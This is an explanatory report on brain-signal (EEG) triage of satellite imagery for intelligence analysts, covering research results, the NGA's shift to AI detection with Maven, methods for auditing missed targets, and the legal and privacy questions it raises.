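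*Towards the automated localisation of targets in rapid image-sifting*, by Matran-Fernandez and Poli, reports the most striking gain from combining viewers. The task was to tell from the EEG whether an airplane was left or right of centre in a picture already known to contain one. The median AUROC for groups of three was up to 21 percentage points higher than for single viewers. Because an AUROC can't exceed 1, the single-viewer median must have been 0.79 or below where the gain was that large, which left plenty of room for improvement. The signal they used, the N2pc, is small, so averaging across viewers had a lot of noise to remove. Combining viewers may help less when targets are detected with the larger P300.

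Matran-Fernandez and Poli compared three ways of pooling EEG data from several people. They averaged the measurements and trained one classifier for the group, averaged the outputs of each person's own classifier, or used another classifier to set each person's weight. Earlier work on other tasks had mostly favoured separate classifiers, since people's responses differ in size and timing.

Groups gained more when their members were about equally good. Suppose one viewer has an AUROC of 0.90 and another has 0.60, with independent errors. Averaging their scores with equal weights gives an AUROC of 0.86, which is lower than the better viewer's alone. With the best weights, the pair reaches just over 0.90, so the weaker viewer adds almost nothing.

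Si, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Group-member selection for RSVP-based collaborative brain-computer interfaces*, looked for a better way to choose partners. Using Zheng and colleagues' recordings of 14 people searching street scenes, they rated every possible partner for each person on two things: how strongly the partner's response to a target stood out from the noise, and how closely its shape matched that of the person's own response. They used part of the recordings to decide how much weight to give each rating. The resulting pairs had significantly higher AUROCs and hit rates, and fewer false positives, than random pairs. They also did better than pairs chosen for equal performance.

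Similar partners are useful in Si and colleagues' method because it averages the EEG before decoding, and two responses that peak at different times partly cancel out. Independent errors are also valuable, so the ideal partner responds to targets in the same way but makes different mistakes. The researchers' measure directly captures only the similarity of the responses.

Adding viewers doesn't always improve performance. Si and colleagues cite an experiment in which some pairs outperformed groups of three or four. They developed a procedure for picking a smaller group from a larger one to save equipment and labour.

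The main objection to using groups for satellite search is labour, because each extra analyst could be searching another scene. In the scene of 3,300 chips with ten targets, suppose triage takes each viewer ten minutes and each flagged chip takes two seconds to check. To catch 90% of the targets, one viewer with an AUROC of 0.80 would leave about 1,770 false alarms, and the work would take 69 minutes in total. Three such viewers with independent errors would leave about 720 false alarms and need 54 person-minutes. If their errors correlated at 0.3, they would leave about 1,200 and need 70 person-minutes. A group might therefore not save any work, but it could still be worthwhile when results are urgent or a miss would be serious.

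### Adding the eyes

An eye tracker can record a second signal from the same analyst without adding labour. Li and colleagues recorded EEG from 43 volunteers and also measured the pupil size and gaze direction of both eyes. Each volunteer did three searches of satellite and aerial pictures, each with two kinds of target that looked alike. The decoder had to label every picture as one kind, the other or neither, so guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 33%.

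The last two columns follow from the balanced accuracy and the share of targets labelled correctly.

| Targets | Accuracy, EEG alone | Accuracy, EEG and eyes | Empty pictures flagged, EEG alone | Empty pictures flagged, EEG and eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and non-civil aircraft | 64.2% | 69.0% | 21% | 12% |
| Storage tanks and "centers" | 69.3% | 74.4% | 22% | 13% |
| Harbours and car parks | 67.5% | 73.1% | 18% | 9% |

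Balanced accuracy rose by only about five points, but the share of empty pictures flagged as targets fell from 21% to 12%. The second change is more useful for triage. In a scene with 3,290 empty chips, it would spare the analyst almost 300 false alarms.

A decoder that used only the eye-tracker features reached 36% to 38%, barely above guessing, or about 46% when the network had learned those features with help from the EEG. The eye-tracker features are useful because they add information that the EEG lacks.

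Not all of the gain came from the eye tracker, since the combined network also had a more elaborate design, including a separate check on whether a picture contained any target. Without that check, the combined network still beat EEG alone by about 3.5 points. The volunteers kept their heads on a chin rest, which an analyst would be unlikely to tolerate for a whole shift, and a tracker that allowed free movement might give poorer data.

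## Is it in use now that AI models read imagery?

Intelligence analysts do not appear to use brain-signal triage today. After DARPA's final tests, the NGA was to choose among three prototypes, but there seems to be no public record that it adopted any of them. Its analysts now start with objects that AI models have detected. For familiar objects, an EEG cap would probably add little to what those models find. Researchers still propose narrower uses, and one NGA project measures analysts' mental state to test whether AI tools help them.

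### What happened to the three prototypes

The three prototypes came from Honeywell, Teledyne, and the team from Columbia and Neuromatters. Teledyne's prototype combined EEG with an eye tracker and searched for several kinds of target in more than one type of imagery. The teams competed over a summer, and an NGA official told Seffers that analysing the results could take six months.

The NGA does not seem to have published the results or its decision. Budget documents might mention a prototype that went into service, but the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (2015) released only part of its 2013 budget book in answer to a freedom-of-information request. A second letter from the agency set the same limit on the 2012 book. A small programme could have continued with little public record.

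Comments from Columbia's team in 2012 suggest the method was being researched rather than used daily. That year, BAE Systems' *Inside the Analyst's Mind* featured Columbia's Paul Sajda as a user of the company's mapping software. Sajda spoke of looking for ways to tap analysts' experience, not of a system in service. The article also credits the method with making analysts 300% more efficient. That would make them four times as fast, the same gain as in Columbia's earlier missile-site test, so this may not be a new result.

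The NGA has since described its search methods to Congress and on its website, and neither account mentions brain signals.

### How the NGA searches imagery in 2026

The agency's main detection system is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI into military work. In 2023, the NGA took over the part that handles imagery. Maven's models mark objects in satellite pictures and video, and send these detections to analysts and other military software. Maven produces millions of detections and has more than 30,000 active users, according to the NGA's deputy director, Markham (2026), in *National Security Space Programs*.

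The search problem is much the same for the models as it was for NIA. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, told The Cipher Brief that a target fills about 0.02 percent of the view and that other countries are trying to hide it. In DARPA's test scene of 315 square kilometres, that would be a patch 250 metres wide, slightly smaller than one of Honeywell's chips.

Analysts increasingly leave the first review of imagery to software. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for ‘always-on intelligence’* describes AI agents that identify objects and flag unusual activity, freeing analysts to work out what the findings mean. The article adds that algorithms still can't interpret context as well as people.

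Officials mostly report gains in speed. Military commands told the NGA that Maven had cut the time needed to detect an object by as much as 80% in some cases. An 80% cut is a fivefold gain, close to the sixfold gains that DARPA's teams reported with EEG, and Maven needs no EEG cap or calibration. But this is a best case, and Markham gives no hit rate or false-positive rate. Whitworth said in a speech that one military targeting team in a recent exercise had gone from sensing a target to engaging it in minutes instead of hours (Breaking Defense, 2025).

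Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. This is a reason not to treat a faster process as proof of a better search, but it doesn't tell us how often the models miss an object, because strikes depend on much besides detection.

Automated tools also do only about 30% of basic analytic work, according to Markham, and the amount of data could triple within five to ten years, according to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. If the 30% refers to working hours, the automated share would have to rise to about 77% for the same staff to handle three times the data. So the backlog that led DARPA to start NIA is still a problem, even though the agency has chosen a different remedy.

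China is working on software that would take over more of the interpretation. *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026) describes the Air Target Agent System, which Chinese researchers presented in April 2026. Without human help, a large language model breaks a task into steps, chooses an algorithm for each one and recovers when a step fails. The system is also meant to draw conclusions from what it detects, which NGA officials still assign to analysts. Its developers say it shortens analysis. However, Wang Lei of the Chinese Academy of Sciences spoke of exploring "larger-scale, real application scenarios" in future, so the system may not yet have had much real use.

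### Is human vision still the better detector?

DARPA started NIA believing that no detector in use was better than human vision. *Mind Meld for Sat Sort* acknowledged that software could help "a bit". The NGA now says Maven's benefits include improved accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It gives no figures and doesn't say which objects it means or whether the models have reached that level yet.

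Analysts also miss targets. Honeywell's found 87% of the missile sites when searching by hand. A fair comparison would give analysts and a model the same scenes and count both hits and false alarms. The NGA invites companies to submit vision models for a 90-day accreditation, which could supply the models' half of the comparison. If the NGA published those results alongside analysts' scores on the same images, outsiders could test DARPA's premise directly.

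Even if analysts are still more accurate than software on any one scene, as DARPA assumed, triage could be the worse choice, because software can examine far more scenes and may find more targets overall. Suppose analysts have time for a tenth of the scenes and find 87% of the targets in them, or about 9% of all the targets. If triage made them two and a half times as fast, they could cover a quarter of the scenes, and at Honeywell's best hit rate of 96% they would find 24% of the targets. A model that scanned every scene would find more than that even if it caught only 60% of the targets, though somebody would still have to check its false alarms, which could take a great deal of time.

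Triage also uses only a small part of what human vision can do, because the analyst sees each chip only briefly. An image model beat EEG alone in most of the ELIPformer tests, and the sonar software at its loosest setting beat every viewer. These results suggest that software can beat a decoder that uses EEG from an analyst's brief look, though they don't show that it can beat an analyst who studies the image carefully.

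Whitworth said that people are still needed to train the models and make sure they are right. The NGA also finds warning, which means noticing a departure from a normal pattern, harder than finding known objects. Whitworth told Defense One (2025) that warning would require new models that can, in a way, reason about what they detect.

### Uses that might remain

Brain-signal triage might help with a target that has few training examples. An analyst can look for a new launcher after seeing one photograph, while a detector trained in the usual way needs many labelled pictures. The analyst could watch a stream of chips to find more examples, which engineers would use to train the detector. If one chip in 330 contained a launcher, a stream of 6,600 chips would contain 20 launchers and take 11 minutes to show at ten chips a second.

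This plan has two problems. People often miss unfamiliar objects at that speed, as Sandia's baggage screeners did, and some image models need very little to start searching. CLIP, for example, needed only a typed word to look for planes. The NGA also expects generative AI to help it discover new types of objects. EEG would therefore be most useful for an object that analysts recognise instantly but image models can't find from a description or a few pictures. Even then, a button press might be enough, because the aim is to collect 20 examples rather than to find every launcher.

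EEG could also help sort the AI's detections. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025), the agency uses AI to sift through "the millions of detectors we get a day", by which Whitworth presumably meant detections. Checking a million of them at two seconds each would take about 70 analysts a full working day. At ten a second, one person could view them all in 28 hours.

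C3Vision and CT2WS ran software first and EEG second. But the false alarms that a good modern detector still makes probably look a lot like targets, and EEG is weak at rejecting look-alikes. A second AI model could also recheck the detector's list, so a useful trial would compare the EEG cap with both a second model and analysts pressing a button.

#### Judging what matters

Models can detect every truck in a scene, but an analyst may care about only one of them. EEG might pick up that judgement without requiring the analyst to do anything. In the face experiment by Ma and colleagues, volunteers silently noted when a face matched the description, without pressing a key, and matching faces still evoked a larger response from about 250 to 600 milliseconds. The response therefore can't have come from preparing to press a key, which might have contributed in experiments where volunteers pressed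 one for every target.

However, each description named something visible in the face, such as a smile, and each face appeared for half a second. Whether a truck matters may depend on the road it is on, the buildings nearby and what was there last week. An analyst can't work that out in half a second, so the EEG from that half-second can't show whether the truck matters.

The setup also takes time. In *Self-Calibrating BCIs*, each volunteer viewed 1,120 faces for just over nine minutes in total, but the session lasted about an hour. In an hour, a person could judge that many pictures with a mouse, at about three seconds each. An analyst who wore the EEG cap all day would spread the setup time over many more pictures, which would make the comparison fairer to EEG.

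#### Labelling pictures for AI

Training detectors takes a huge number of labelled pictures, and the NGA has planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling, probably over several years. If an analyst's brain signals could label ten pictures a second, the agency might save a lot of money.

In the ELIPformer satellite data, each volunteer saw about 14,000 pictures, 560 of which contained a plane. Checking every picture at two seconds each would take nearly eight hours. The table gives a rough estimate of what happens if a first pass selects the likely planes and a person checks only those. It uses the average accuracies from the plane tests, rounded to 83%, 87% and 89%, and assumes that each method is equally accurate on pictures with and without planes.

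| First pass | Planes kept, out of 560 | Pictures to check | Viewing and checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG alone | 465 | 2,750 | 1 h 55 min |
| Image model alone | 487 | 2,230 | 1 h 14 min |
| Both | 498 | 1,980 | 1 h 29 min |

EEG would save about six of the eight hours, but the image model alone would save more time and miss fewer planes. Adding EEG to the image model would recover another 11 planes but take 15 more minutes, not counting the time to fit the cap.

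EEG labels are also less detailed than most detectors need. A score indicates that a chip may contain a target, but engineers usually train a detector on boxes drawn around each object. Analysts already make structured records of what they observe, and the NGA is working on converting these into labels. This is an easier source of labels and would require no extra recording.

### EEG while the eyes move freely

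Analysts could also wear the cap while searching images as usual. An eye tracker would record each fixation, a brief pause of the eyes on one spot, and a decoder would score the EEG from that moment. Analysts would still see the surroundings that chips cut out, and the tracker would show which object prompted a response. Teledyne tried this combination during the NIA years, as did a small company that DARPA (2012) described as having matched EEG to eye fixations and adapted the method for intelligence work and training.

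Sharma, Martínez Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Target and Non-Target Fixations with EEG and Eye Tracking*, tested free viewing in cluttered scenes. They asked 36 volunteers to search 70 simulated workshops for tools and 70 computer desktops for icons. The workshops contained 250 objects on average. The volunteers saw the target for five seconds, then searched however they liked and clicked on it when they found it. The classifier had to distinguish the first fixation on the target from earlier fixations on other things. The researchers used equal numbers of each, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

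| Information used | Trained on the same person | Trained on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, EEG and fixation length | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| Fixation length alone | 70.8% | About 71% |
| EEG alone, new method | 72.5% | Above 72.5% |
| EEG and fixation length, new method | 78.9% | 83.6% |

The classifier did better when trained on other people's data than on the same person's, probably because it had about 6,300 training examples from other people and fewer than 200 from the same person. Accuracy stayed roughly stable as scenes became more crowded. Both results are encouraging for satellite imagery, but accuracy fell when the classifier was trained on one kind of scene and tested on the other, so an agency would need training recordings of people searching satellite scenes.

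Much of the result may come from how long people look. Fixation length alone reached 71%, and on desktops it beat EEG alone (75.1% against 66.9%) when the researchers trained and tested on the same person. The EEG from the target fixation could also include more than recognition, such as the decision to stop or the preparation to move the hand, because the volunteers were about to stop searching and click. A better test would have people keep searching after each find and report the targets only at the end.

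Real searches have far more fixations on empty ground than on targets. At three fixations a second, an analyst makes 3,600 in 20 minutes. If ten of those land on targets, a classifier that is right 83.6% of the time would correctly flag about eight of them and wrongly flag about 590 others.

Pooling many fixations makes the task easier. *Cognition and Neuroergonomics Collaborative Technology Alliance Final Report* (Touryan and Lee, 2021) describes a US Army project in which one group's target was motorcycles and another's was Humvees, in a simulated environment. EEGNet scored the fixations, and the researchers combined the scores for each type of object. Each group's target ranked near the top. A computer could use this method to infer what a group is interested in, but an agency normally knows what its analysts are looking for.

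Free viewing also loses the speed that triage gains by keeping the analyst's eyes still. To be useful, it would have to catch targets that the analyst looked at but did not report. Sharma and colleagues did not test this, because their volunteers clicked on the targets they found.

### Measuring analysts to test AI tools

The NGA has more recently paid for brain-related research to measure how AI tools affect the people who use them. HRL Laboratories' *HRL to Make SENSE of Analyst Neuro-Ergonomics* (2023) announced the project, called Sensemaking Effectiveness using Neurocognitive Signatures of Efficiency (SENSE). HRL also developed CT2WS, but in SENSE the AI tool finds the objects, rather than the analyst's brain. The analyst confirms them, and SENSE records how the analyst copes.

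The concern is that a tool could raise an analyst's output at first but cause overload later. Evelyn Kim, who leads the project, said it would track accuracy, the rate of work, and how quickly and severely an analyst tires. HRL planned to use several sensors that don't interfere with the work, and to make the system suitable for testing any tool. The announcement doesn't say whether the sensors include EEG.

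Overload is a reasonable worry at the speeds commanders want. Whitworth said Army leaders hoped to use Maven to help a unit choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

EEG would work better for detecting analysts' fatigue than for triage, because fatigue develops over minutes, so the software can average many responses instead of decoding the response to each picture. An analyst who confirms a detection every two seconds produces 300 responses in ten minutes.

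The brain measurements would still have to add something to what a computer can record without them. Slower answers may already show that an analyst is tired. An early warning of mistakes would be valuable, because in live work nobody knows straight away which answers are wrong. To show that brain measurements give such a warning, HRL would have to find that they predict an analyst's later mistakes better than response times do.

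## How can people check what the filter leaves out?

To find out what a brain-signal filter leaves out, an agency must have someone look at image chips the system did not flag. Checking the flagged chips reveals false alarms but not missed targets. A quick random check can rule out only a very large number of misses, and a check thorough enough to rule out missed targets in one scene can take longer than the triage. Planting targets or having a second analyst read the images reveals more for the same effort, but both methods tend to make the filter look better than it is.

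### Why a low score is hard to question

A decoder calculates a chip's score from voltages. Engineers can work out which electrodes and moments lowered the score, but this doesn't show what is in the picture. The score may be low because the ground is empty, because the analyst blinked, because the analyst missed a helipad, or because the response came too late for the decoder. As Mathan and colleagues point out in Honeywell's patent on ranking, the brain response is a valid sign that a target is absent only if the viewer processed the picture effectively. Monitoring the viewer's state can detect a blink, but not that an alert analyst had too little time to recognise a helipad.

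Asking the analyst is unlikely to help. The UCSD analysts each saw more than 16,000 chips in about 40 minutes. Mary Potter found that people could pick out a picture from a description at roughly this speed, but soon forgot most of the pictures they had seen. An analyst probably couldn't say whether a particular chip had appeared, or why it had seemed empty.

Engineers can run an image model on the same picture twice and get the same score, but they can't repeat an analyst's viewing exactly. An analyst who sees an image chip again may be more tired, and may guess that someone has a question about it. A better decoder could rescore the stored EEG, but it won't recover a target if the analyst's brain never responded to it.

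The records also don't show misses. When the system flags an empty roof, the analyst sees the mistake within minutes, but nobody is alerted if it fails to flag a helipad. An agency could run the system for a year and learn what share of its flags were right without learning its hit rate, the share of real targets it flagged.

Hand searches have the same weakness. Makeig knew how many helipads UCSD's analysts had missed when searching by hand only because the team later searched the area systematically, following the honeycomb grid without rapid presentation.

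### Ranking or removing

A triage system can keep low-scoring areas available to the analyst or remove them from the search. Honeywell's contour map keeps them available, so an analyst who sees a low-scoring area beside a high-scoring one can still zoom into it. *Neurophysiologically driven high speed image triage system and method* (Mathan, Ververs and colleagues, 2010) contrasts the map with Columbia's early experiments, which sorted a sequence of pictures without showing where each one belonged in a larger scene. Columbia later added the pictures' positions to its list.

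If an analyst runs out of time after checking the top-ranked 10% of a 3,300-chip scene, the ranking has in effect removed the other 2,970 chips. Another analyst can still review them if the agency keeps the scores and records where the first one stopped.

UCSD's zeroing rule made it harder to check what the filter left out. The ground stayed visible on the map, but every chip in a burst that the analyst had reported as empty got a score of zero. On average, about 13,500 of the 16,662 chips tied for the lowest score, so reviewers couldn't use the scores to choose which of those to check next. The system could have stored the original scores alongside the zeros.

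Computer vision that runs before analysts view the imagery can remove areas of ground from it entirely, as the sonar software did with some of the mines at its strictest setting.

Whoever sets the threshold for checking is deciding how much a missed target matters. A chip is worth checking if

chance of a target × cost of missing it > cost of checking

In UCSD's test, about 13 of the 13,500 unflagged chips contained a helipad, or one in 1,040. At two seconds per chip, an analyst would need about 35 minutes to find each extra helipad. Stopping at the flagged chips therefore makes sense only if finding one more helipad is worth less than those 35 minutes. That may be true when an agency is updating a map of helipads, but it would hardly be true of a missile site near a planned flight path.

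Engineers can't choose the threshold when they write the software, because they don't know what each search is for. An analyst with ten more scenes waiting has a reason to set it too high. The person who will act on the result knows most about the harm a miss would do, so that person should choose the threshold, after the analyst explains how much work it would create.

### Why the verification pass is not an independent check

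The verification pass can't restore missed targets. It is also a weak check on the flags if the same analyst does both passes, because the analyst has the same idea of what a helipad looks like and has just reacted to the same chip. Someone who mistakes a round water tank for a helipad after seeing it for a tenth of a second may make the same mistake after looking for two seconds.

Highlighting parts of an image can also make people search the rest less carefully. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tested this in *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* They tracked the eyes of 47 untrained volunteers as they looked for targets hidden in visual noise. For some volunteers, software marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors.

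When the marks showed where a target might be, people did better overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than similar targets in searches without marks. In a second experiment, the marks gave information about what an object was instead of where to look, and detection of unmarked targets did not drop significantly. In both experiments, people who had the marks looked at a smaller part of the image. A triage map is closer to the marks in the first experiment, because it shows the analyst where to look.

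Experience seems to reduce this kind of deference without removing it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. The radiologists saw a suggested rating, not a highlighted area, so the figures don't predict how often an analyst would overlook an unmarked helipad.

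A second person could do the verification pass without seeing the scores. The software could also mix in some random unflagged chips and show all the chips alike, with their surroundings but no tint. UCSD's average analyst had 3,153 flagged chips, so adding 300 others would lengthen a chip-by-chip check by about a tenth. The verifier wouldn't know which chips the system had flagged, and the agency would get a small audit of the unflagged ones.

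### What a random sample can show

Suppose a share *p* of the unflagged chips contain a target, and an auditor examines *n* of them at random. The chance of finding no target is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*np*)

This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if the auditor finds nothing, we can say with 95% confidence that *p* is no more than about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With a clean sample of 300, *p* could still be as high as 1%. That would mean 135 missed targets among UCSD's 13,500 unflagged chips. The system flagged 99 targets, so its hit rate could be as low as 99 out of 234, or 42%. The table compares larger samples, and its last column uses the 13 misses that UCSD's system made on average.

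| Unflagged chips examined | Time at two seconds each | Most misses a clean sample allows | Lowest possible hit rate | Chance of a clean sample with 13 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 min | 135 | 42% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 33 min | 41 | 71% | 37% |
| 3,100 | 1 h 43 min | 13 | 88% | 3% |

A sample of 300 would contain no helipads three times out of four, even though the system had missed 13. A sample of 3,100 would probably contain about three. The auditor could then estimate that the system had missed 13 in all, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 38. Checking 3,100 chips would take two and a half times as long as the triage. The formula slightly overestimates the sample needed when the sample is a large part of the whole. For a limit of 13, 2,800 chips would be enough, but checking them would still take more than an hour and a half.

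Agencies could spread the checks over many scenes. If auditors examined 300 unflagged chips in each of ten similar scenes and found no targets, then on average at most about 0.1% of the unflagged chips in those scenes would contain one. This would take ten minutes a scene and show how well the filter works in general, but any one of the ten scenes could still contain many missed targets.

Auditors could also look first where misses are most likely. If the decoder ranked unreported targets as well as it did in UCSD's later airplane experiment, the top-ranked fifth of the unflagged chips would contain about 70% of the missed targets. A sample of 300 from that fifth would include one missed helipad on average, compared with 0.3 for a sample of the same size from all the unflagged chips. But a target that evokes no response is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so some of the sample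 should still be random. The sample should also include any ground that software excluded before the analyst saw it.

All these limits assume that the auditor recognises every target. Honeywell's analysts found 87% of the missile sites by hand, and an auditor with that hit rate would have to raise the limit of 135 misses to 155. An auditor who found only a quarter of the targets, as UCSD's analysts did in their hurried hand searches, would have to raise it to 540.

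### Planted targets and second readers

An agency could estimate the hit rate without searching for rare misses by planting known targets in the image stream. Planting 20 would add two seconds of viewing. If the system flagged 18 of them, the estimated hit rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. The same targets could train analysts, as Makeig suggested. Analysts would see how strongly the system had registered their response to each one and try to make the response stronger.

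However, the result applies only to targets like the planted ones. For the two UCSD analysts who trained on airplanes, the decoders had AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.93 in training but 0.66 and 0.71 with real helipads, some of which were faint or partly hidden. A fair test would include faint and partly hidden targets in realistic proportions. Engineers should also insert the targets before the software cuts the scene into chips, so that some fall across chip edges and others lie in areas the software might exclude.

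Planting targets also makes them more common. Adding 20 to a scene with ten real targets triples the number, which may make the analyst more willing to report one. The measured hit rate could then be higher than the rate in searches without planted targets. The agency must also remove every planted target before passing on the findings, because a fake missile site in an intelligence report could do more harm than a missed one.

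A second reader, by contrast, deals with the real targets in the scene. If the two readers work independently, their overlap gives an estimate of the total:

total targets ≈ (first reader's finds × second reader's finds) ÷ finds in common

Suppose the first reader finds 99 targets, the second finds 80, and 71 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 99 × 80 ÷ 71, or about 112, so the first reader missed about 13, nine of which the second reader found.

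The estimate is too low if both readers miss the same difficult targets. With 76 finds in common instead of 71, the formula gives a total of 104, which would mean the first reader missed only five. This is a risk if both readers watch a rapid stream, where people tend to miss the same targets.

A second reader who searches slowly by hand should make fewer of the same errors. But hand searches take so long that an agency could do this for only a few scenes. It could plant targets in every session to catch a tired analyst or a failing decoder, take random samples from ordinary scenes, and save the second reader for searches where a miss would be serious.

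### How a detector inherits blind spots

BAE Systems quotes Columbia's Paul Sajda describing brain signals as "an extra output channel to record and annotate data". A detector trained on those annotations can learn what the analyst overlooked as well as what they saw.

In a hypothetical example, a set of training pictures contains 1,000 launchers, of which 800 look typical and 200 are camouflaged. The analyst's EEG picks out 90% of the typical ones and 20% of the camouflaged ones.

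| Launchers | Real number | EEG label "target" | EEG label "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| Camouflaged | 200 | 40 | 160 |

For every camouflaged launcher labeled "target", the detector receives four labeled "empty", so it may learn to treat camouflage as a sign of empty ground. Suppose it finds all the typical launchers and none of the camouflaged ones, so that its true hit rate is 80%.

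If the engineers test the detector against the same EEG labels, it finds 720 of 760 supposed targets, an apparent hit rate of 95%. This test doesn't reveal the detector's worst failure, and it counts as false alarms the 80 typical launchers that the detector correctly found but the analyst missed.

An analyst who overlooks a camouflaged launcher makes a mistake in one scene, but a detector with the same weakness can miss such launchers in every scene the agency searches. Pooling labels from several analysts helps only if they overlook different things.

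Engineers can reduce the problem by treating a low EEG score as "unknown" instead of "empty". They also need test pictures whose contents they know from another source, such as a slow search by several people or records from the ground. Someone could tamper with a decoder or its training recordings to make it ignore certain targets, so an agency would need to protect both and regularly retest the decoder on data it trusts.

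### Who is responsible when the brain responds first?

Legal scholars have mostly discussed weapons that a brain signal could fire. Triage is less direct, because an analyst examines the flagged chips before anyone acts on them. The scholars' arguments are still useful for working out what that examination has to achieve.

White (2008), in *Brave New World*, argued that weapons triggered by brain signals would blur the line between thought and action. To prove the war crime of wilful killing, a prosecutor normally has to establish both a voluntary act and a guilty state of mind. If a weapon fired as soon as the operator's brain recognised a figure, before the operator had worked out whether it was a soldier or a civilian, it might be impossible to prove either the act or the state of mind.

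White cites the Columbia and Honeywell work on image search as evidence that a computer could detect a target from brain activity before the person pressed a button. The work is weak support for a weapon because Columbia's experiment only sorted pictures for a person to look at later.

White also draws on experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet, whose volunteers flexed a wrist whenever they chose. Brain activity began about 350 milliseconds before they were aware of deciding to move. Libet suggested that the conscious mind could still veto the movement at the last moment. White worries that a weapon triggered by the earlier activity would take away that chance.

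The legal scholar Stephen Morse replies that the law sets its own standards of responsibility, and that findings about the brain do little to change them. Morse writes, "Brains do not commit crimes; people commit crimes." Morse adds that courts will almost never have a recording of a defendant's brain from the time of a crime. White answers that courts probably would have one if the crime involved these weapons. Triage would produce such recordings too, but a P300 can't show whether an analyst thought an object was a lawful target.

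White proposes extending the responsibility of commanders and weapon designers. Under existing law, a prosecutor must show that a commander was the offender's superior, knew or had reason to suspect that a crime was happening or about to happen, and failed to take appropriate measures. White argues that people who approve weapons with an unreasonable risk of war crimes should also be liable, partly because the operator may not know how often the weapon makes mistakes. Lloyd and Lambert, in *Neurotechnology & the law*, also see gaps in the law on command responsibility and criminal liability.

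The gap may be narrower than White suggests. The Royal Society's *Brain Waves Module 3* (2012) reports the same concerns, but also notes that courts can already try people who knowingly help others commit war crimes, and have tried suppliers of poison gas. In either case, audits would provide important evidence. A commander who has read that analysts wrongly confirm one target in ten can't later claim ignorance of the risk.

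*Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) considers a weapon that works much like triage. A soldier watches a rapid stream of pictures from an armed vehicle, and the soldier's brain response to a target fires the vehicle's machine gun. Koecke concludes that this would be unlawful, because the soldier could neither predict nor veto the shot.

Koecke rejects the idea that the weapon could be proved safe by testing whether a soldier's fast responses matched the same soldier's considered judgements. Koecke argues that the law demands constant care to spare civilians during an operation, not only before it, and that letting the soldier decide consciously is an obvious safer option. Koecke also cites an experiment in which people had to respond to armed figures and spare unarmed ones, with median error rates of 5% to 12%. If a 5% rate applied to every picture, a display of two pictures a second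 would produce an error every ten seconds on average.

An attacker must weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage. The legal scholar Gregor Noll takes the stricter view that this requires an inner debate in language, which no instant response can provide. Koecke replies that soldiers in combat seldom reason in words either, and instead objects to the weapon because of the missing veto.

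Koecke acknowledges that some lawyers would use these risks to restrict particular attacks rather than ban the weapon, and that such weapons may never exist. Gielas (2025), in *Warfare at the speed of thought*, is more certain about the technology and calls brain-computer interfaces "no longer speculative". Koecke also assumes that the brain's response comes before awareness, which neuroscientists dispute in the case of the P300. But the argument doesn't depend on this assumption, because a soldier who becomes aware of a civilian after 400 milliseconds still can't stop a gun that fires after 500.

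Triage partly meets Koecke's objection, because the analyst can reject any flagged chip during the verification pass, but nobody has the same chance to correct a miss. This could matter in planning an attack, since analysts searching for launchers aren't looking for schools. A planner who saw a launcher marked on the map with nothing around it might wrongly assume that the surrounding buildings were unimportant. Someone would have to examine the area again with civilians in mind.

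Blaming analysts for a weak brain response would be unfair because they can't control it. Analysts control which flagged objects they confirm, and their managers control the display speed, the threshold and the amount of auditing. If an alert analyst follows the procedure but misses a launcher shown for a tenth of a second, whoever chose that display speed is mainly responsible.

### Which rules apply?

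Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to review whether new weapons and means of warfare are legal. Search software could fall under this rule if its use is close enough to an attack. Koecke quotes the legal scholar Justin McClelland, who applies the rule to systems that "analyse target data and then provide a target solution or profile". A triage system that fed a strike list might well qualify, while one that helped update a map of helipads probably would not.

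The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but White notes that the Defense Department requires all its weapons to conform to international law. The January 2023 version of the department's Directive 3000.09 also requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers weapon systems, so it would not normally govern a tool that only helps analysts search.

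The more relevant standard for ordinary searches is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the US Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015. Under it, analysts should describe the quality of their sources and methods and explain how uncertain their conclusions are. An analyst who relied on triage and reported only "no launchers found" would fall short of this. In a better report, the analyst would explain that they viewed 3,300 chips at ten a second and examined the 174 that the system flagged. They would add that an auditor found no launchers in a random sample of 300 unflagged chips, so up to 31 of the unflagged chips could still contain one.

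## What does brain recording mean for the analyst?

A triage recording can show an employer how alert an analyst was and, once someone has checked what was actually on the ground, which targets the analyst missed. It is less reliable for judging workload or whether the analyst found a picture familiar. As of 2026, the rules give analysts at US intelligence agencies little protection. State privacy laws mostly regulate businesses, UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology is not binding, and the EU's workplace ban covers inferring emotions, not whether someone recognized an image. Much of an analyst's protection therefore depends on what the agency promises about consent, performance reviews and deleting the data.

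### What else is in the recording?

Makeig wrote that the UCSD project had taught the team to respect how much EEG reveals about "subject state, response, and intentions". Some of this information is much easier to read from EEG than the rest.

Alertness is the easiest to measure, because software can average many responses. Makeig was working on the problem well before NIA and co-wrote a 1993 Navy report on an alertness monitor. But a low reading doesn't show why the analyst is less alert. They may have slept badly, or may just be bored with the images.

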